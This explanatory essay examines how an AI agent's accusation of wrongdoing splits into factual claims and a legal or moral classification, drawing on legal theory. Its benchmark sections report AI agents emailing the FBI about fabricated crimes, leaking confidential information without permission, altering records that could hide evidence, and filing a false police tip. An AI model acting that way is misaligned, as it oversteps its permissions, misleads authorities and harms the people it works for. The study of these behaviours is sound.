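# Separating uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about their legal or moral classification when an AI system judges that wrongdoing is occurring

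## What an AI system claims when it says that wrongdoing is occurring

An AI system that reports wrongdoing makes two claims: that certain things happened, and that they are unlawful or morally wrong. It may describe events accurately but misjudge how the law treats them, or apply the law sensibly to events that never took place. Lawyers have long separated questions of fact from questions of law, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fully describe an act such as a betrayal without also judging it. The distinction became practical for AI once developers began connecting language models, which are programs that produce text, to tools such as email and web browsers. A model with such tools, called an agent, can send its accusation to someone who may act on it.

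### A two-dollar fee and the FBI

One such accusation comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and ordered stock by email from suppliers whose replies another model wrote. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean net worth over its five runs, about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model tried to report a crime to the FBI.

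The trouble began when the model treated its goods as delivered while they were still on the way, and its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread the rules. A business fails in the simulation after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees, but the model treated ten days without sales as enough. It looked for a support team that did not exist, appealed to an "Executive Team", and announced that the business was closing. The business was still open in the simulation, which kept charging the account $2 a day.

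At message 311 the model complained of "unauthorized fee charges". By message 359 it was writing to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", alleging theft and unauthorised system access, among other things. Later it cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal statute against breaking into computers. The simulation reminds an agent to keep working whenever it stops using its tools, and by then the model was treating these routine reminders as possible crimes too.

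The model correctly put the funds it called stolen at $24 and the remaining balance at $476, which is what twelve daily fees leave of $500. It made errors of fact in saying that the business had ended and that someone had compromised the vending machine's system. Nothing in the log that Backlund and Petersson print supports the second claim.

Even if the model was right that the business had closed and the $2 kept going out anyway, it made a legal error. A charge that continues after a cancellation is ordinarily a matter for a refund, or perhaps a contract claim. Theft would require at least somebody who took the money knowing they had no right to it, and a computer crime would require somebody who got into a system without permission. The model had neither when it called the fee a federal offence.

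However, the email also asserted a break-in, which never happened. If that claim is assumed to be true as well, "computer crime" is a fair name and there is no legal error. How much of the mistake was legal depends on which description of the facts is assumed, and separating the legal part from the factual part can be much harder than it is here.

A second model in the same test made a purer factual error. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking $272.50 and sending nothing. The supplier had sent the goods; the model had checked its inventory once, before they came. Had the accusation been true, a demand for a refund would have been perfectly reasonable. (The model's further demand for $30,500 in damages, on one second's notice, would not.)

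These are unusual runs by models that Anthropic has long since replaced, so they are poor evidence of how often current agents do anything similar. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same family, describes a successor to Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year and a variant in which several agents compete. The FBI email is useful because its parts are easy to separate.

### Agents that write to outsiders

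Unlike the vending machine test, some tests deliberately show an agent apparent misconduct and record what it does. In May 2025 Theo Browne, a software developer, published one called SnitchBench, which Willison (2025) describes and partly repeats in *How often do LLMs snitch?*. The model plays an internal auditing tool at a fictional drug company. It reads documents about deaths that the company is hiding from regulators, and it has a log and an email account. In the version that tells the model to "act boldly in service of your values", models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4 and three others wrote to the government in every run, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter.

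In his own reruns, Willison gave several models the same four documents. Claude Opus 4 wrote to two federal addresses and reported more than 102 serious adverse events and at least 12 deaths. o4-mini wrote only to the company's compliance and legal officers, and reported 85 events and 7 deaths. Both models described the conduct as data manipulation, but they disagreed about how many people had died, perhaps because the documents contain more than one count.

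Willison regards the exercise as play-acting, because a model will send email if it is told to follow its conscience, shown documents that plainly describe illegal activity, and given an email tool. That seems right. Browne decided in advance both what had happened and that it was wrong, so SnitchBench measures a model's willingness to report but not its ability to tell a sound accusation from a bad one. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (the document that a developer publishes about a model's testing) includes a warning, quoted by Willison, that such reporting could misfire when a model has "incomplete or misleading information".

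The 2025 paper *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* defines whistleblowing by a model as disclosing suspected misconduct to parties outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The researchers gave agents ordinary work to do in a varied set of staged misconduct scenarios and counted disclosures. Rates differed widely between model families. They fell when the assigned task was more complex and rose substantially when the instructions included a nudge to act morally. They also fell when agents had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave them obvious things to do other than report.

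Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the researchers also checked for this using the models' outputs and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They found less evidence that the models recognised the tests than in comparable earlier work.

In these findings, a busier agent reports less and one that has just read a line about morality reports more, whatever the files contain. None of the findings concerns the strength of the evidence or the clarity of the law, so anyone who receives such a report should be slow to infer from its existence that the sender had good grounds.

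More recently, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported simulations run by researchers at Anthropic and several other organisations. In one scenario, an agent inside an AI company finds that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The researchers ran 13 models 20 times each and counted the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three runs, six models did so in one run each, and the other six never did. These results are hardly comparable with the much higher rates in SnitchBench, because the scenarios and instructions differ and because Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures by adjusting their scenarios against particular models. Twenty runs per model are also too few to rank the models.

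In another of their scenarios, an agent works on the laptop of a founder who is winding up his company. He wants investors to hear that $180,000 is left to distribute. The files show that a further $35,000 went to him personally, labelled as a consulting fee. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records in a way that could hide evidence in 13 of 20 runs. In at least one run it instead told the lawyer handling the closure what it had found and later, after the founder had ordered it to stop, warned investors not to rely on the figure. The warning, as Lynch and colleagues quote it, is about the figure and contains no accusation of an offence. They still count the disclosure as a failure, partly because a model may be mistaken about its user's guilt, in which case they think it is safer for the model to refuse further help.

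All of that was staged, but in July 2026 a message from an agent reached a real police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* gives the wording, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, though it had seen nobody. Police later found the tip in the site's records, flagged as spam, and nobody had passed it to investigators. The tip was not about an employer or a user, and the police had already classified the case as a homicide, so the model's error was entirely about the facts.

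### The clinic

In most of these cases, either the factual claim or its legal or moral classification was absurd or settled in advance. In the following invented case, a careful observer could be wrong about both.

A clinic bills a public insurer for treating patients, and a manager oversees the billing. The clinic's AI billing assistant can read the appointment calendar and the claims sent to the insurer, and it can send email. The assistant notices that the clinic regularly bills appointments scheduled for 45 minutes as 60-minute sessions. The insurer's tariff, which sets the payment for each service, includes an item for a 60-minute session but does not specify whether the time a clinician spends writing notes counts.

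The assistant concludes that the clinic is defrauding the insurer. Several different questions lie under that sentence.

| Question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the sessions last? | Factual | Accounts from patients and clinicians; the calendar shows only the planned time |
| Did clinicians write notes in the remaining 15 minutes? | Factual | Time stamps in the patient records |
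| What did the manager know about the practice, and what did she think the tariff allowed? | Factual | Her emails, staff instructions, earlier queries to the insurer |
| Does note-writing count towards the 60 minutes? | Classification | The wording and purpose of the tariff, the insurer's guidance, rulings on similar items |

The tariff does not specify whether time spent on notes counts, but this matters only if clinicians spent the remaining quarter of an hour on notes. If the appointments ran to a full hour, the calendar is misleading and there is nothing to classify. If clinicians saw patients for 45 minutes and then went to lunch, the claims are false on any reading of the tariff. If they wrote notes and notes do not count, the clinic has billed too much. Fraud ordinarily also requires that somebody knew the claim was false or meant to deceive, so whether this was fraud again depends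 on what the manager knew or intended.

The assistant has seen a calendar and a set of claims, but it can see almost nothing listed in the right-hand column of the table.

### The terms, and what has to be settled

A *factual proposition* is a claim about what happened, or about what someone knew or intended, that leaves out whether the conduct was lawful or right. "The manager knew that the sessions lasted 45 minutes" is a factual proposition, even though it is harder to prove than the length of a session.

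*Classification* is the step from a fixed description of the facts to a verdict such as "fraud", "unlawful" or "wrong". People can classify the same events differently. When Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip, it also disclosed other incidents in which its models had misused websites. Fortune reports that the company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", a model's habit of working around a restriction when it should stop. The US government's task force on advanced AI, quoted in The Times of Israel, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use", which comes close to naming an offence.

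Laws usually define a wrong by its *elements*, conditions that must all hold before the wrong has occurred. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, The Times of Israel notes that Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour for "a person" to give police information about an offence when he "knows he has no information relating to such offense". Nobody disputes what Claude Haiku 4.5 entered in the form. Whether the model itself committed the offence would depend on whether a language model is a person and whether it can know anything in the statute's sense. Further work on the website's records would not settle the first question and probably would not settle the second.

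*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which claims prove true. If a forecaster gives a probability of 70% to each of a hundred claims and about seventy prove true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Assessing calibration requires a long record, because a single claim cannot show it, and someone who can find out afterwards which claims were true.

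An auditor could establish how long a session lasted. It is less clear what would prove a claim about the tariff true. A court might one day rule on it, or the insurer might announce a view, and the two might disagree. A single confidence figure for "the clinic is committing fraud" would combine doubts about the minutes, the manager and the tariff, so a person checking the assistant's work could not tell from it where to look.

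Whether anything better is possible depends on three questions. Can the claim be split, so that one could state the facts in full without passing judgment? Does the classification have a right answer, or do law and morality sometimes leave open whether an act is a wrong? Can anyone test a system's confidence in each part separately? The answer to the third question depends heavily on the answers to the first two. If the tariff does not determine whether notes count, there are no right and wrong answers against which to score the assistant's confidence that they don't count, however reliable it may be about the minutes.

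## Splitting an accusation into facts and a classification

A person checking the billing assistant's claim that the clinic is committing fraud can separate the facts from the classification in five steps: name the wrong, list its elements, restate each element in words that do not judge, mark what still needs judging, and test the result on two people who disagree about the verdict. Lawyers routinely do most of this. Restating the elements without judgment is harder than it looks, and some philosophers think it is impossible for many words.

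### The clinic, element by element

The assistant might use "fraud" to mean a crime, grounds for a civil claim by the insurer, or plain overbilling, which requires no guilty mind. Suppose it means the civil wrong of knowingly submitting a false claim for public money. Legal systems differ in the details, but roughly four elements must hold: someone submitted a claim for payment, the claim was false, the person responsible knew it was false, and the falsehood was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay.

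Suppose also that an audit has found out what the assistant could not see. For one appointment, the elements then come apart as follows.

| Element | What happened, in words that do not judge | What still needs judging |
|---|---|---|
| Someone submitted a claim | The clinic sent the insurer a form with the code for the 60-minute item | Nothing that anyone is likely to dispute |
| The claim was false | The clinician was with the patient from 10:00 to 10:45 and wrote notes until 11:00 | Whether the tariff's 60 minutes include the notes |
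| The manager knew that it was false | The manager believed that notes did not count | Whether her belief was correct |
| The falsehood was material | The insurer refused two similar claims last year after learning about the notes | Whether that is enough to make the 15 minutes material |

The middle column needs wording that doesn't settle the classification. "The session lasted 45 minutes" sounds like a plain report, but a manager who counts notes as part of a session would say that it lasted an hour, so using that sentence settles the dispute about the tariff. "The clinician was with the patient for 45 minutes" leaves the dispute open. The vending machine model made the same mistake on a larger scale when it wrote to the FBI about "unauthorized fee charges", because "unauthorized" was the accusation.

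You can test the column by showing it to an investigator at the insurer who thinks this was fraud and to the clinic's lawyer, who thinks it was not. If the lawyer says a sentence is untrue, somebody should check the time stamps. If she says it assumes what the investigator has to prove, it needs rewriting. If she accepts every sentence but says something is missing, perhaps that the insurer's helpline once told the manager that notes count, that should be added. If both eventually accept the description as accurate and complete, any remaining disagreement is about the classification.

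Passing the test shows only that a description leaves open the question the two people disagree about. The description can still be false, because they can agree on something false.

### How courts keep the parts separate

Courts have good reasons to record facts and conclusions separately, and US courts have developed ways to do so. *Rethinking Legislative Facts* (Proctor, 2024), a law review article, uses a framework from the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks in which a court resolves a dispute by declaring the law, finding the facts and then applying the law to them, with classification as part of that last step.

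Applying a law to the facts is sometimes mechanical. In *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026), Proctor gives the example of a law that grants extra pay to military reservists who serve during a declared national emergency. A reservist who did so gets the money. But if "adjacent" can only be defined as something like "near", somebody has to judge whether a point five miles from a forty-mile railway line is adjacent to it. Proctor also separates the legal conclusion from the decision about what to do next, which officials often have some freedom to make. The assistant's choice to email the insurer would be a decision about what to do next.

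A judge in a US federal civil case may ask the jury for written answers to separate factual questions, called a special verdict, and then apply the law to those answers. A judge who decides such a case without a jury must state findings of fact and conclusions of law separately. An appeals court can then correct the conclusions without changing the findings, which it must generally accept unless they are clearly wrong.

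In *Ferry v. Livingston* (1885), which Proctor discusses, a trial court's findings of fact let the Supreme Court apply its own reading of a legal term. An importer disputed the duty on seeds for beets, cabbages, turnips and mangel-wurzels (a root vegetable grown mostly for cattle), and the case depended on whether they were "garden seeds". The trial court had made special findings about where people grew each plant and who or what ate it. The Supreme Court read "garden seeds" as roughly seeds for a plot beside the house that feeds the household, and concluded from those findings that the beet and cabbage seeds qualified and the others did not. It could not have done this if the trial court had reported only its verdict on each seed. An insurer that receives an email saying "fraud" has much the same problem, because the email gives it no facts to which it can apply its own definition.

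*Railroad Co. v. Stout* (1874) shows that people can agree on what happened and still have to decide whether it was negligent. A six-year-old boy had crushed his foot while playing on a railway turntable. The company argued that because nobody disputed how the accident happened, its negligence was a question of law for the judge. The Supreme Court left the question to the jury.

Congress wrote this division into the statute that governs when a federal court may overturn a state court's decision in a criminal case. The court may do so if the decision was contrary to established federal law, applied that law unreasonably, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts. In *Williams v. Taylor* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the first two grounds have independent meanings. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, doubted that they are mutually exclusive, because a court that extends a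 precedent to a new situation may be answering a question of law. The justices disagreed about the boundary between law and its application. They did not dispute the boundary between facts and application, which matters more for an accusation.

Court documents are not always worded neutrally, however. A special verdict form can require the jury to decide whether the defendant was "negligent", which treats a classification as a fact. Agreed facts in court also don't always reflect real agreement. The Legal Writing Institute, an association of law teachers, explains that parties can admit a fact simply by failing to counter it. A manager who never sees the assistant's email cannot counter its claims, so the manager's silence does not show agreement.

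### Programs that reason from factors

Researchers in AI and law built a similar division into software decades before language models. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, and its successor CATO compared trade secret disputes by their "factors", which are typical fact patterns that help one side. For example, the owner might have taken security measures, or might have already told outsiders the secret. A person read each case and marked its factors, and the program used them to generate arguments.

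In *Predicting Outcomes of Case-Based Legal Arguments*, Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003) tested IBP, a program that predicts the outcomes of trade secret cases in stages. IBP used a model of trade secret law to sort each case's factors by legal issue, predicted which side would win each issue, and combined the results into a prediction for the case. It was right in just over 90% of the test cases and beat several standard machine-learning methods that predicted the outcome directly from the factors.

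That is decent evidence for taking the elements one at a time, but all the programs in the comparison started from factors that people had marked. Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically Classifying Case Texts and Predicting Outcomes*, later used a program called SMILE to find the factors in descriptions of the facts. SMILE was much weaker at finding factors than IBP was at predicting from them, and the two together had only some success. Modern language models read far better than SMILE did, so its error rate is no longer a good guide to how well a program can find factors.

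A more lasting difficulty is that deciding whether a factor is present can require making part of the classification. One factor in CATO's list is that the defendant obtained the information by deception, but a defendant could admit every word he said to the owner's staff and still deny that he deceived anyone.

### Mixed questions

A mixed question is one about whether established facts satisfy a legal standard. The cases suggest that fact and law are easier to separate in such questions than the name implies.

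In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankrupt company needed a creditor to vote for its reorganisation plan, but its largest creditor, U.S. Bank, opposed it. A board member of the company's parent company sold the parent's claim against the company for $5,000 to a retired surgeon she was romantically involved with, and he would vote for the plan. If he was an "insider", his vote would not count. That depended on whether the sale was at arm's length, meaning as it would be between strangers.

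According to the law firm Patterson Belknap, the bankruptcy court chooses a legal test for who is an insider, finds the "historical facts", and then determines whether those facts satisfy the test. Here the facts included the price, the relationship between the buyer and seller, and what they said to each other about the sale. U.S. Bank and the surgeon could have accepted all of these facts and still disagreed about whether the sale was at "arm's length", so this mixed question can be split into facts and a classification.

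The steps were clear enough, but the Supreme Court had to decide how closely an appeal court should check the last one. Its summary, which FindLaw reproduces, says that mixed questions "are not all alike". Some require a court to develop the law, and appeal courts should usually decide those afresh. Others require a court to work through the details of a particular case, and appeal courts should usually defer on those. The arm's-length question was of the second kind. SCOTUSblog's *Justices approve deferential review of bankruptcy-court determinations on “insider” status* says the opinion leaves that question to the court that saw and heard the witnesses.

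*United States v. Gaudin* (1995) concerned false statements on federal loan documents. The trial judge told the jury that the statements were material as a matter of law, but the Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided this. To decide materiality, the Court explained, a jury must find what the defendant stated and what decision the agency was trying to make, and then judge whether the statement had a natural tendency to influence that decision. At the clinic, the investigator and the lawyer could agree on what the form stated and how the insurer handles claims, and still disagree about whether 15 minutes of note-writing was material.

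A greater difficulty is that the amount left to judge depends on how specific the rule is. In *Nix v. Hedden*, eight years after the garden seeds case, the Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under a tariff. Proctor points out that both cases depended on nearly the same kind of facts, namely how people use various plants. But in *Nix* the court used those facts to interpret the statute and concluded that "vegetables" covers tomatoes, so nobody had to judge afterwards how to classify an importer's tomatoes.

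The same could happen with the clinic's tariff, with no difference in what the clinicians did. If a court ruled that time spent writing notes never counts, an auditor would need only the number of minutes. If it ruled that time "reasonably connected" with treatment counts, somebody would have to judge whether the time spent on these notes qualified.

A usable description can also contain some judgments. Proctor borrows an example from US tax guidance about Donna Lee, who sells cars for a dealer. Eight sentences describe her hours, her commission, who approves her valuations and other details, followed by the conclusion that she is an employee. Those eight sentences would be useful in an argument about that conclusion. The statement that her experience means she needs only "minimal assistance" involves a small judgment about how much help is minimal, but that is a problem only if somebody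 disputes it.

### What the manager knew

The manager's state of mind is a factual matter, but the word "knew" is a problem because people can only know what is true. If notes do count towards the 60 minutes, the manager cannot have known that they don't, whatever she thought. "She knew that the claims were false" therefore includes a verdict on the claims, which the clinic's lawyer cannot accept. "She believed that notes did not count" avoids that verdict, because it could be true on either reading of the tariff. It is still safe to say what she knew about the minutes, once everyone agrees on those.

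Her belief is about the law, but whether she held it is an ordinary factual question. Proctor describes a similar insurance case, *Ritchie Grocer Co. v. Aetna*. The policy insured an employer against theft by staff, but did not cover anyone the employer knew to have committed a "fraudulent or dishonest act". The employer had hired a man knowing that police had once arrested him for breaking into a filling station and selling the tyres he took. The trial court noted that breaking in and taking property is burglary and larceny, and it used the procedure for facts to handle this proposition about criminal law. The rule it was applying came from the insurance policy, so the criminal law was part of the situation to which the court applied that rule.

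In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies had reported their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes, and the parties disputed what that phrase required. The US Supreme Court held that knowledge under the False Claims Act, the main federal statute on false claims for public money, depends on what the defendants actually thought and believed, not on whether a reasonable person might have read the phrase in their favour. Under that rule, a manager who believed that notes did not count and billed for them anyway could meet the Act's knowledge requirement even though the tariff is unclear. The claims would still have to be false, so somebody would still have to interpret the tariff.

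Claims about intent can be split in a similar way. "She meant to deceive the insurer" is a claim about what she believed and what she wanted the insurer's staff to believe. Recklessness involves both a fact about the person's state of mind and a judgment about the risk. Many US criminal codes define it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager could admit that she saw a risk of overbilling and ignored it, but argue that this was justified because the insurer takes months to answer a query. Nobody could determine from her emails whether the risk was "unjustifiable".

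### Words that describe and judge

An accusation of recklessness is fairly easy to split into facts and a classification because lawyers have defined "reckless". "Cruel" and "treacherous" have no such definition, at least in ordinary use. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call such evaluative terms "thick", in contrast to "thin" terms such as "wrong", which describe very little.

One natural view is that a thick term is a description with an attitude attached. "Cruel" would then mean something like "causes suffering for no good purpose", said with disapproval, and an honest reporter could give the description and keep the disapproval to himself. (Even here, "good" needs attention.)

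John McDowell attacked this view in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). If the description were separable, an outsider with no interest in why people object to cruelty could learn it and then apply "cruel" to new cases just as its users do. McDowell saw no reason to expect this. People apply the word to a slap, a long silence, a joke that goes on too long and sometimes a kindness. Someone who did not understand why these acts matter might see nothing they have in common. Without that understanding, the outsider could not work out from a list of examples which new acts are cruel.

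Williams made a similar argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), but he allowed that a visiting anthropologist could learn to use a community's thick terms by imagining its point of view without sharing it.

Simon Blackburn replied that the things people find funny also have no obvious pattern apart from people's tendency to laugh at them, yet a joke is still distinct from the laughter. An act's features can likewise be distinct from people's response to them, even without such a pattern. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, suggested that a thick term may give its description only in outline. Calling an act cruel might mean saying that it is wrong because of certain features to do with suffering, without specifying which. This account keeps both the description and the evaluation, and it explains why the outsider can't follow the term's use, since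 one has to make the evaluation to fill in the outline.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that people must pick up some pattern when they learn the word "cruel", because they learn it from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. McDowell could answer that they do, but that only someone who understands the point of the word can see the pattern.

This debate is still open. If McDowell is right, no glossary could translate every accusation of cruelty into neutral terms in advance, and a system that relied on one would misapply the concept. But a report describes a single case. McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, so there is always something besides the cruelty to describe. Suppose a nurse put a patient's call bell out of reach for six hours after the patient had complained about her. The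 nurse's manager and the patient's daughter could both accept that description and still disagree about whether the act was cruel.

The argument is stronger against the idea that a neutral observer could select the facts. Few people would mention the position of a call bell unless they were already thinking of cruelty or neglect. The same problem comes up in law. In *The Analytic Distinction between Questions of Fact and Questions of Law*, Smith (2009) discusses a model by Christopher Enright in which evidence proves facts, facts satisfy elements, and each element is a generalisation of the facts it covers. For instance, a meadow is land, so it satisfies the "land" element of trespass. Smith finds the model circular because any event has endlessly many facts, and one must already have the legal concepts to pick out the relevant ones.

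This seems a strong objection to Enright's account of what facts are. It is less serious for someone checking an accusation, who can openly start from the alleged wrong and look for facts that bear on it. But the resulting list can be slanted as a whole even if every sentence in it is true and neutral. The billing assistant found the calendar and the claims because it was looking for a mismatch, and nothing prompted it to check when clinicians wrote their notes. The lawyer in the test must therefore be able to add facts as well as contest them.

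### Labels and who decides

Pardo and Allen (2017), in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, first published in 2003, reject the distinction between questions of law and questions of fact. They deny that the difference is ontological (that the two concern different sorts of thing), epistemological (that people come to know them in different ways) or analytical (that some definition could sort one from the other). In their view, the labels "law" and "fact" are used to allocate decisions for practical reasons. The allocation depends on the relationship between judge and jury, conventions about what the two words mean, and whether a matter is of general importance or specific to one event.

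Much of what courts do fits this thesis. Judges treat whether a legislature has repealed a statute as a question of law, although it is a historical question. Whether the tyre thief had committed burglary was a question of criminal law, but a court handled it as one of fact. Courts in the United States have disagreed about whether someone's status as an "employee" is a question of law, a question of fact or a mixed question.

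Smith reports that the High Court of Australia also found no satisfactory universal test for the distinction. Under one Australian rule, when a statute uses a word in its ordinary sense and the evidence could reasonably support either answer, whether the word applies is a question of fact. In an English case, a man named Brutus had disrupted a tennis match at Wimbledon in 1971 to protest against apartheid, and a court had to decide whether his behaviour was "insulting". Calling that a question of fact determines who answers it, but two spectators who saw the same protest could still answer differently.

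Even if Pardo and Allen are right, the accusation against the clinic can still be split, because the split does not require its parts to differ in kind. "The tariff excludes notes" may be just as factual as "the clinician left the patient at 10:45", but they are still different claims, and an assistant could be right about one and wrong about the other. A time stamp helps establish when the clinician left, but not what the tariff excludes.

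Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, comes close to this position. She objects that the pragmatic account adds nothing to our understanding of the distinction, and takes up a suggestion Allen and Pardo made in passing, that the real contrast is between legal and non-legal facts. The two differ legally because they have different consequences in court. This contrast separates the meaning of the tariff from the length of the appointment quite well, but it helps less with "the clinic committed fraud", which depends on both.

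Another reply, *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* (2004), accepts the critique as general legal theory but argues that it doesn't explain why judges use the two labels with fundamental consistency. The article proposes that questions of fact are those that survive the court's initial screening and call for inductive inferences (from evidence to what probably happened) about the events in dispute, and that all other questions are questions of law. The minutes and the manager's beliefs fit the description of a question of fact well. The railway's negligence fits it less well, since nobody disputed what had happened to the boy, unless a judgment about how a careful company behaves also counts as an inference. The court in *Stout* did speak of "inferences", so the proposal may cover negligence too.

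More recent writers mostly accept that labeling an issue "law" or "fact" allocates authority to decide it, but they disagree about how that authority should be allocated. Nunn (2021), in *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice*, holds that an issue typically gets its label because a decision on it would seem legitimate only from a particular decision maker. Proctor draws a firmer line, arguing that law ends where a judge can no longer claim to be describing a rule that a lawmaker made, and that any further judgment needed belongs to the factfinder. She calls this "not a theory of epistemology but a theory of authority".

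Smith is the exception, and insists that an analytic line exists. He objects to the view that courts simply choose whichever label lets them intervene when they want to, because its proponents assume that nothing deeper explains when courts want to intervene. His objection is reasonable, but the explanation could be about institutions, as Nunn thinks, and have little to do with the nature of facts.

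Proctor also compares what scholars call questions that lie between law and fact. Kenneth Culp Davis would call them questions of law, Jeffrey Pojanowski's approach treats them as questions of policy, and Proctor's treats them as questions of fact. All three can identify these questions, which is more useful to someone checking an accusation than agreeing on a name for them would be.

### A division relative to an agreed description

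Only a modest version of the split survives these arguments. No vocabulary is neutral for every purpose, and nothing in the nature of law or fact determines where description must end and classification begin. But people who disagree about the verdict on a particular accusation can usually agree on a description of the conduct and then dispute how to classify it.

The line between fact and classification depends on who is disagreeing and about what. The investigator and the lawyer can both treat "The clinician was with the patient for 45 minutes" as a fact. If the patient remembers a full hour, the duration becomes a disputed fact again. If the tariff paid only for "active treatment", "with the patient" would be too vague, and the lawyer would want to know what the clinician was doing during those 45 minutes.

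People can also agree too easily. Two auditors who both dislike the clinic might accept "the manager concealed the notes" when she had only never mentioned them, and so treat the judgment in "concealed" as a fact. The best person to test a description on is someone who would be harmed if the accusation were upheld. A billing assistant working alone has no such person to ask. It can try to imagine the manager's objections, but a system that has already concluded there was fraud may be bad at this, as people often are once they have made up their minds.

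If the manager and the investigator agree about the minutes, the notes and what she believed, any remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the tariff. Better records of the appointment would not resolve it, and there may be no correct interpretation.

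## Whether legal classifications have right answers

Suppose nobody disputes the audit's findings on the minutes, the notes and the manager's belief, or that the 15 minutes were material. The billing was then unlawful if the tariff's 60 minutes exclude notes, and lawful otherwise. If the assistant estimates a 60% probability that the billing was unlawful, the uncertainty cannot be about what happened. Legal philosophers disagree about what else it could be about.

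### Unknown, unsettled and indeterminate law

The law might be settled without the assistant knowing it. Perhaps the insurer issued a binding rule ten years ago that notes never count, and the assistant has not found it. The 60% then measures the assistant's ignorance of the rule, and a lawyer who had read it would put the figure at or near 100%.

The law could instead be unsettled, meaning that nobody with the authority to answer the question has done so yet. For example, two tribunals might have disagreed about notes, with an appeal due in the spring. No existing document would settle the question, and even an expert lawyer could only argue for one reading and guess how the appeal would go.

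Or the law could be indeterminate. The tariff's wording, its purpose, earlier rulings and every relevant legal principle might together fail to settle whether notes count. There would then be no right answer to find, even for someone who knew all of the law and reasoned without error.

Unsettled and indeterminate law are easy to confuse, since in both cases experts disagree and no court has ruled. Law can also be both. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge must deliver a judgment and may not answer "non liquet" (it is not clear), even where the law has a gap. The court will therefore rule on the tariff in the spring whether or not the law already contained an answer. Much of legal philosophy since the 1960s concerns how often unsettled law is also indeterminate.

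### A settled core and an open edge

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a rule stated in general words has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) uses his best-known example, a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but only doubtfully covers toy cars and bicycles. A judge applies the rule to cases in the core but has discretion in the penumbra, meaning that she can give good reasons for either answer and the law requires neither.

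Hart thought this was unavoidable because rule-makers cannot foresee every case and often haven't decided what they want until one comes up. A council that banned vehicles for peace and quiet has probably never considered how much quiet it would give up to let a child drive a toy car. The officials who wrote the tariff may never have asked whether a session includes notes. Billing a 20-minute appointment as 60 minutes is in the core, while billing 45 minutes plus notes is probably in the penumbra, at least until a court rules.

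If so, "60% likely to be unlawful" is a category mistake on Hart's view, because there is no right answer for the assistant to be unsure of. The assistant could still be 60% confident, for example, that the question is in the core after all, or that a judge would use her discretion to rule against the clinic.

One difficulty for Hart is that judges rarely describe themselves as choosing. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a young man who had poisoned his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, argued that the judges treated this principle as law that already bound them. If principles are part of the law, a judge may still be bound by law when the rules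 don't settle a case.

Discretion also seems unfair to the loser. If a judge makes new law against the clinic, the manager is penalized for breaking a rule that did not exist when she sent the form. Hart replied that where the law is unclear, nobody is justified in expecting a particular ruling. That is a decent answer if the manager believed that notes did not count, but a poor one if her lawyer had assured her that they did.

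### Right answers in hard cases

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tim later denies that it binds him. The community is divided over whether a contract is sacrilegious because it was signed on a Sunday. Very few legislators considered this question when they voted on the statute, and the legislature is now evenly split on it. Even so, Dworkin argues that the question may well have a right answer.

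He begins with concepts such as "valid contract", "liable" and "crime", which he calls dispositive. A judge has at least a provisional duty to decide one way if such a concept applies and the other way if it does not. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the negation of "valid", so they assume that every contract is one or the other. It may be hard to find out which, but it is also hard to find out whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, and few people conclude that there is no answer to that.

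Dworkin considers two ways to deny this. The first is to say that there is a third category between valid and invalid, as middle age lies between youth and old age. He agrees that a legal system could work like that. It might call a contract "inchoate" if one party was between 16 and 20, and let the judge decide whether to enforce it. But lawyers have no such category and do not argue as if they did. The second is to accept that there are only two categories but say that in borderline cases it is true neither that a contract is valid nor that it is invalid. Similarly, a man can be at an age when it is a mistake to say either that he is middle-aged or that he isn't.

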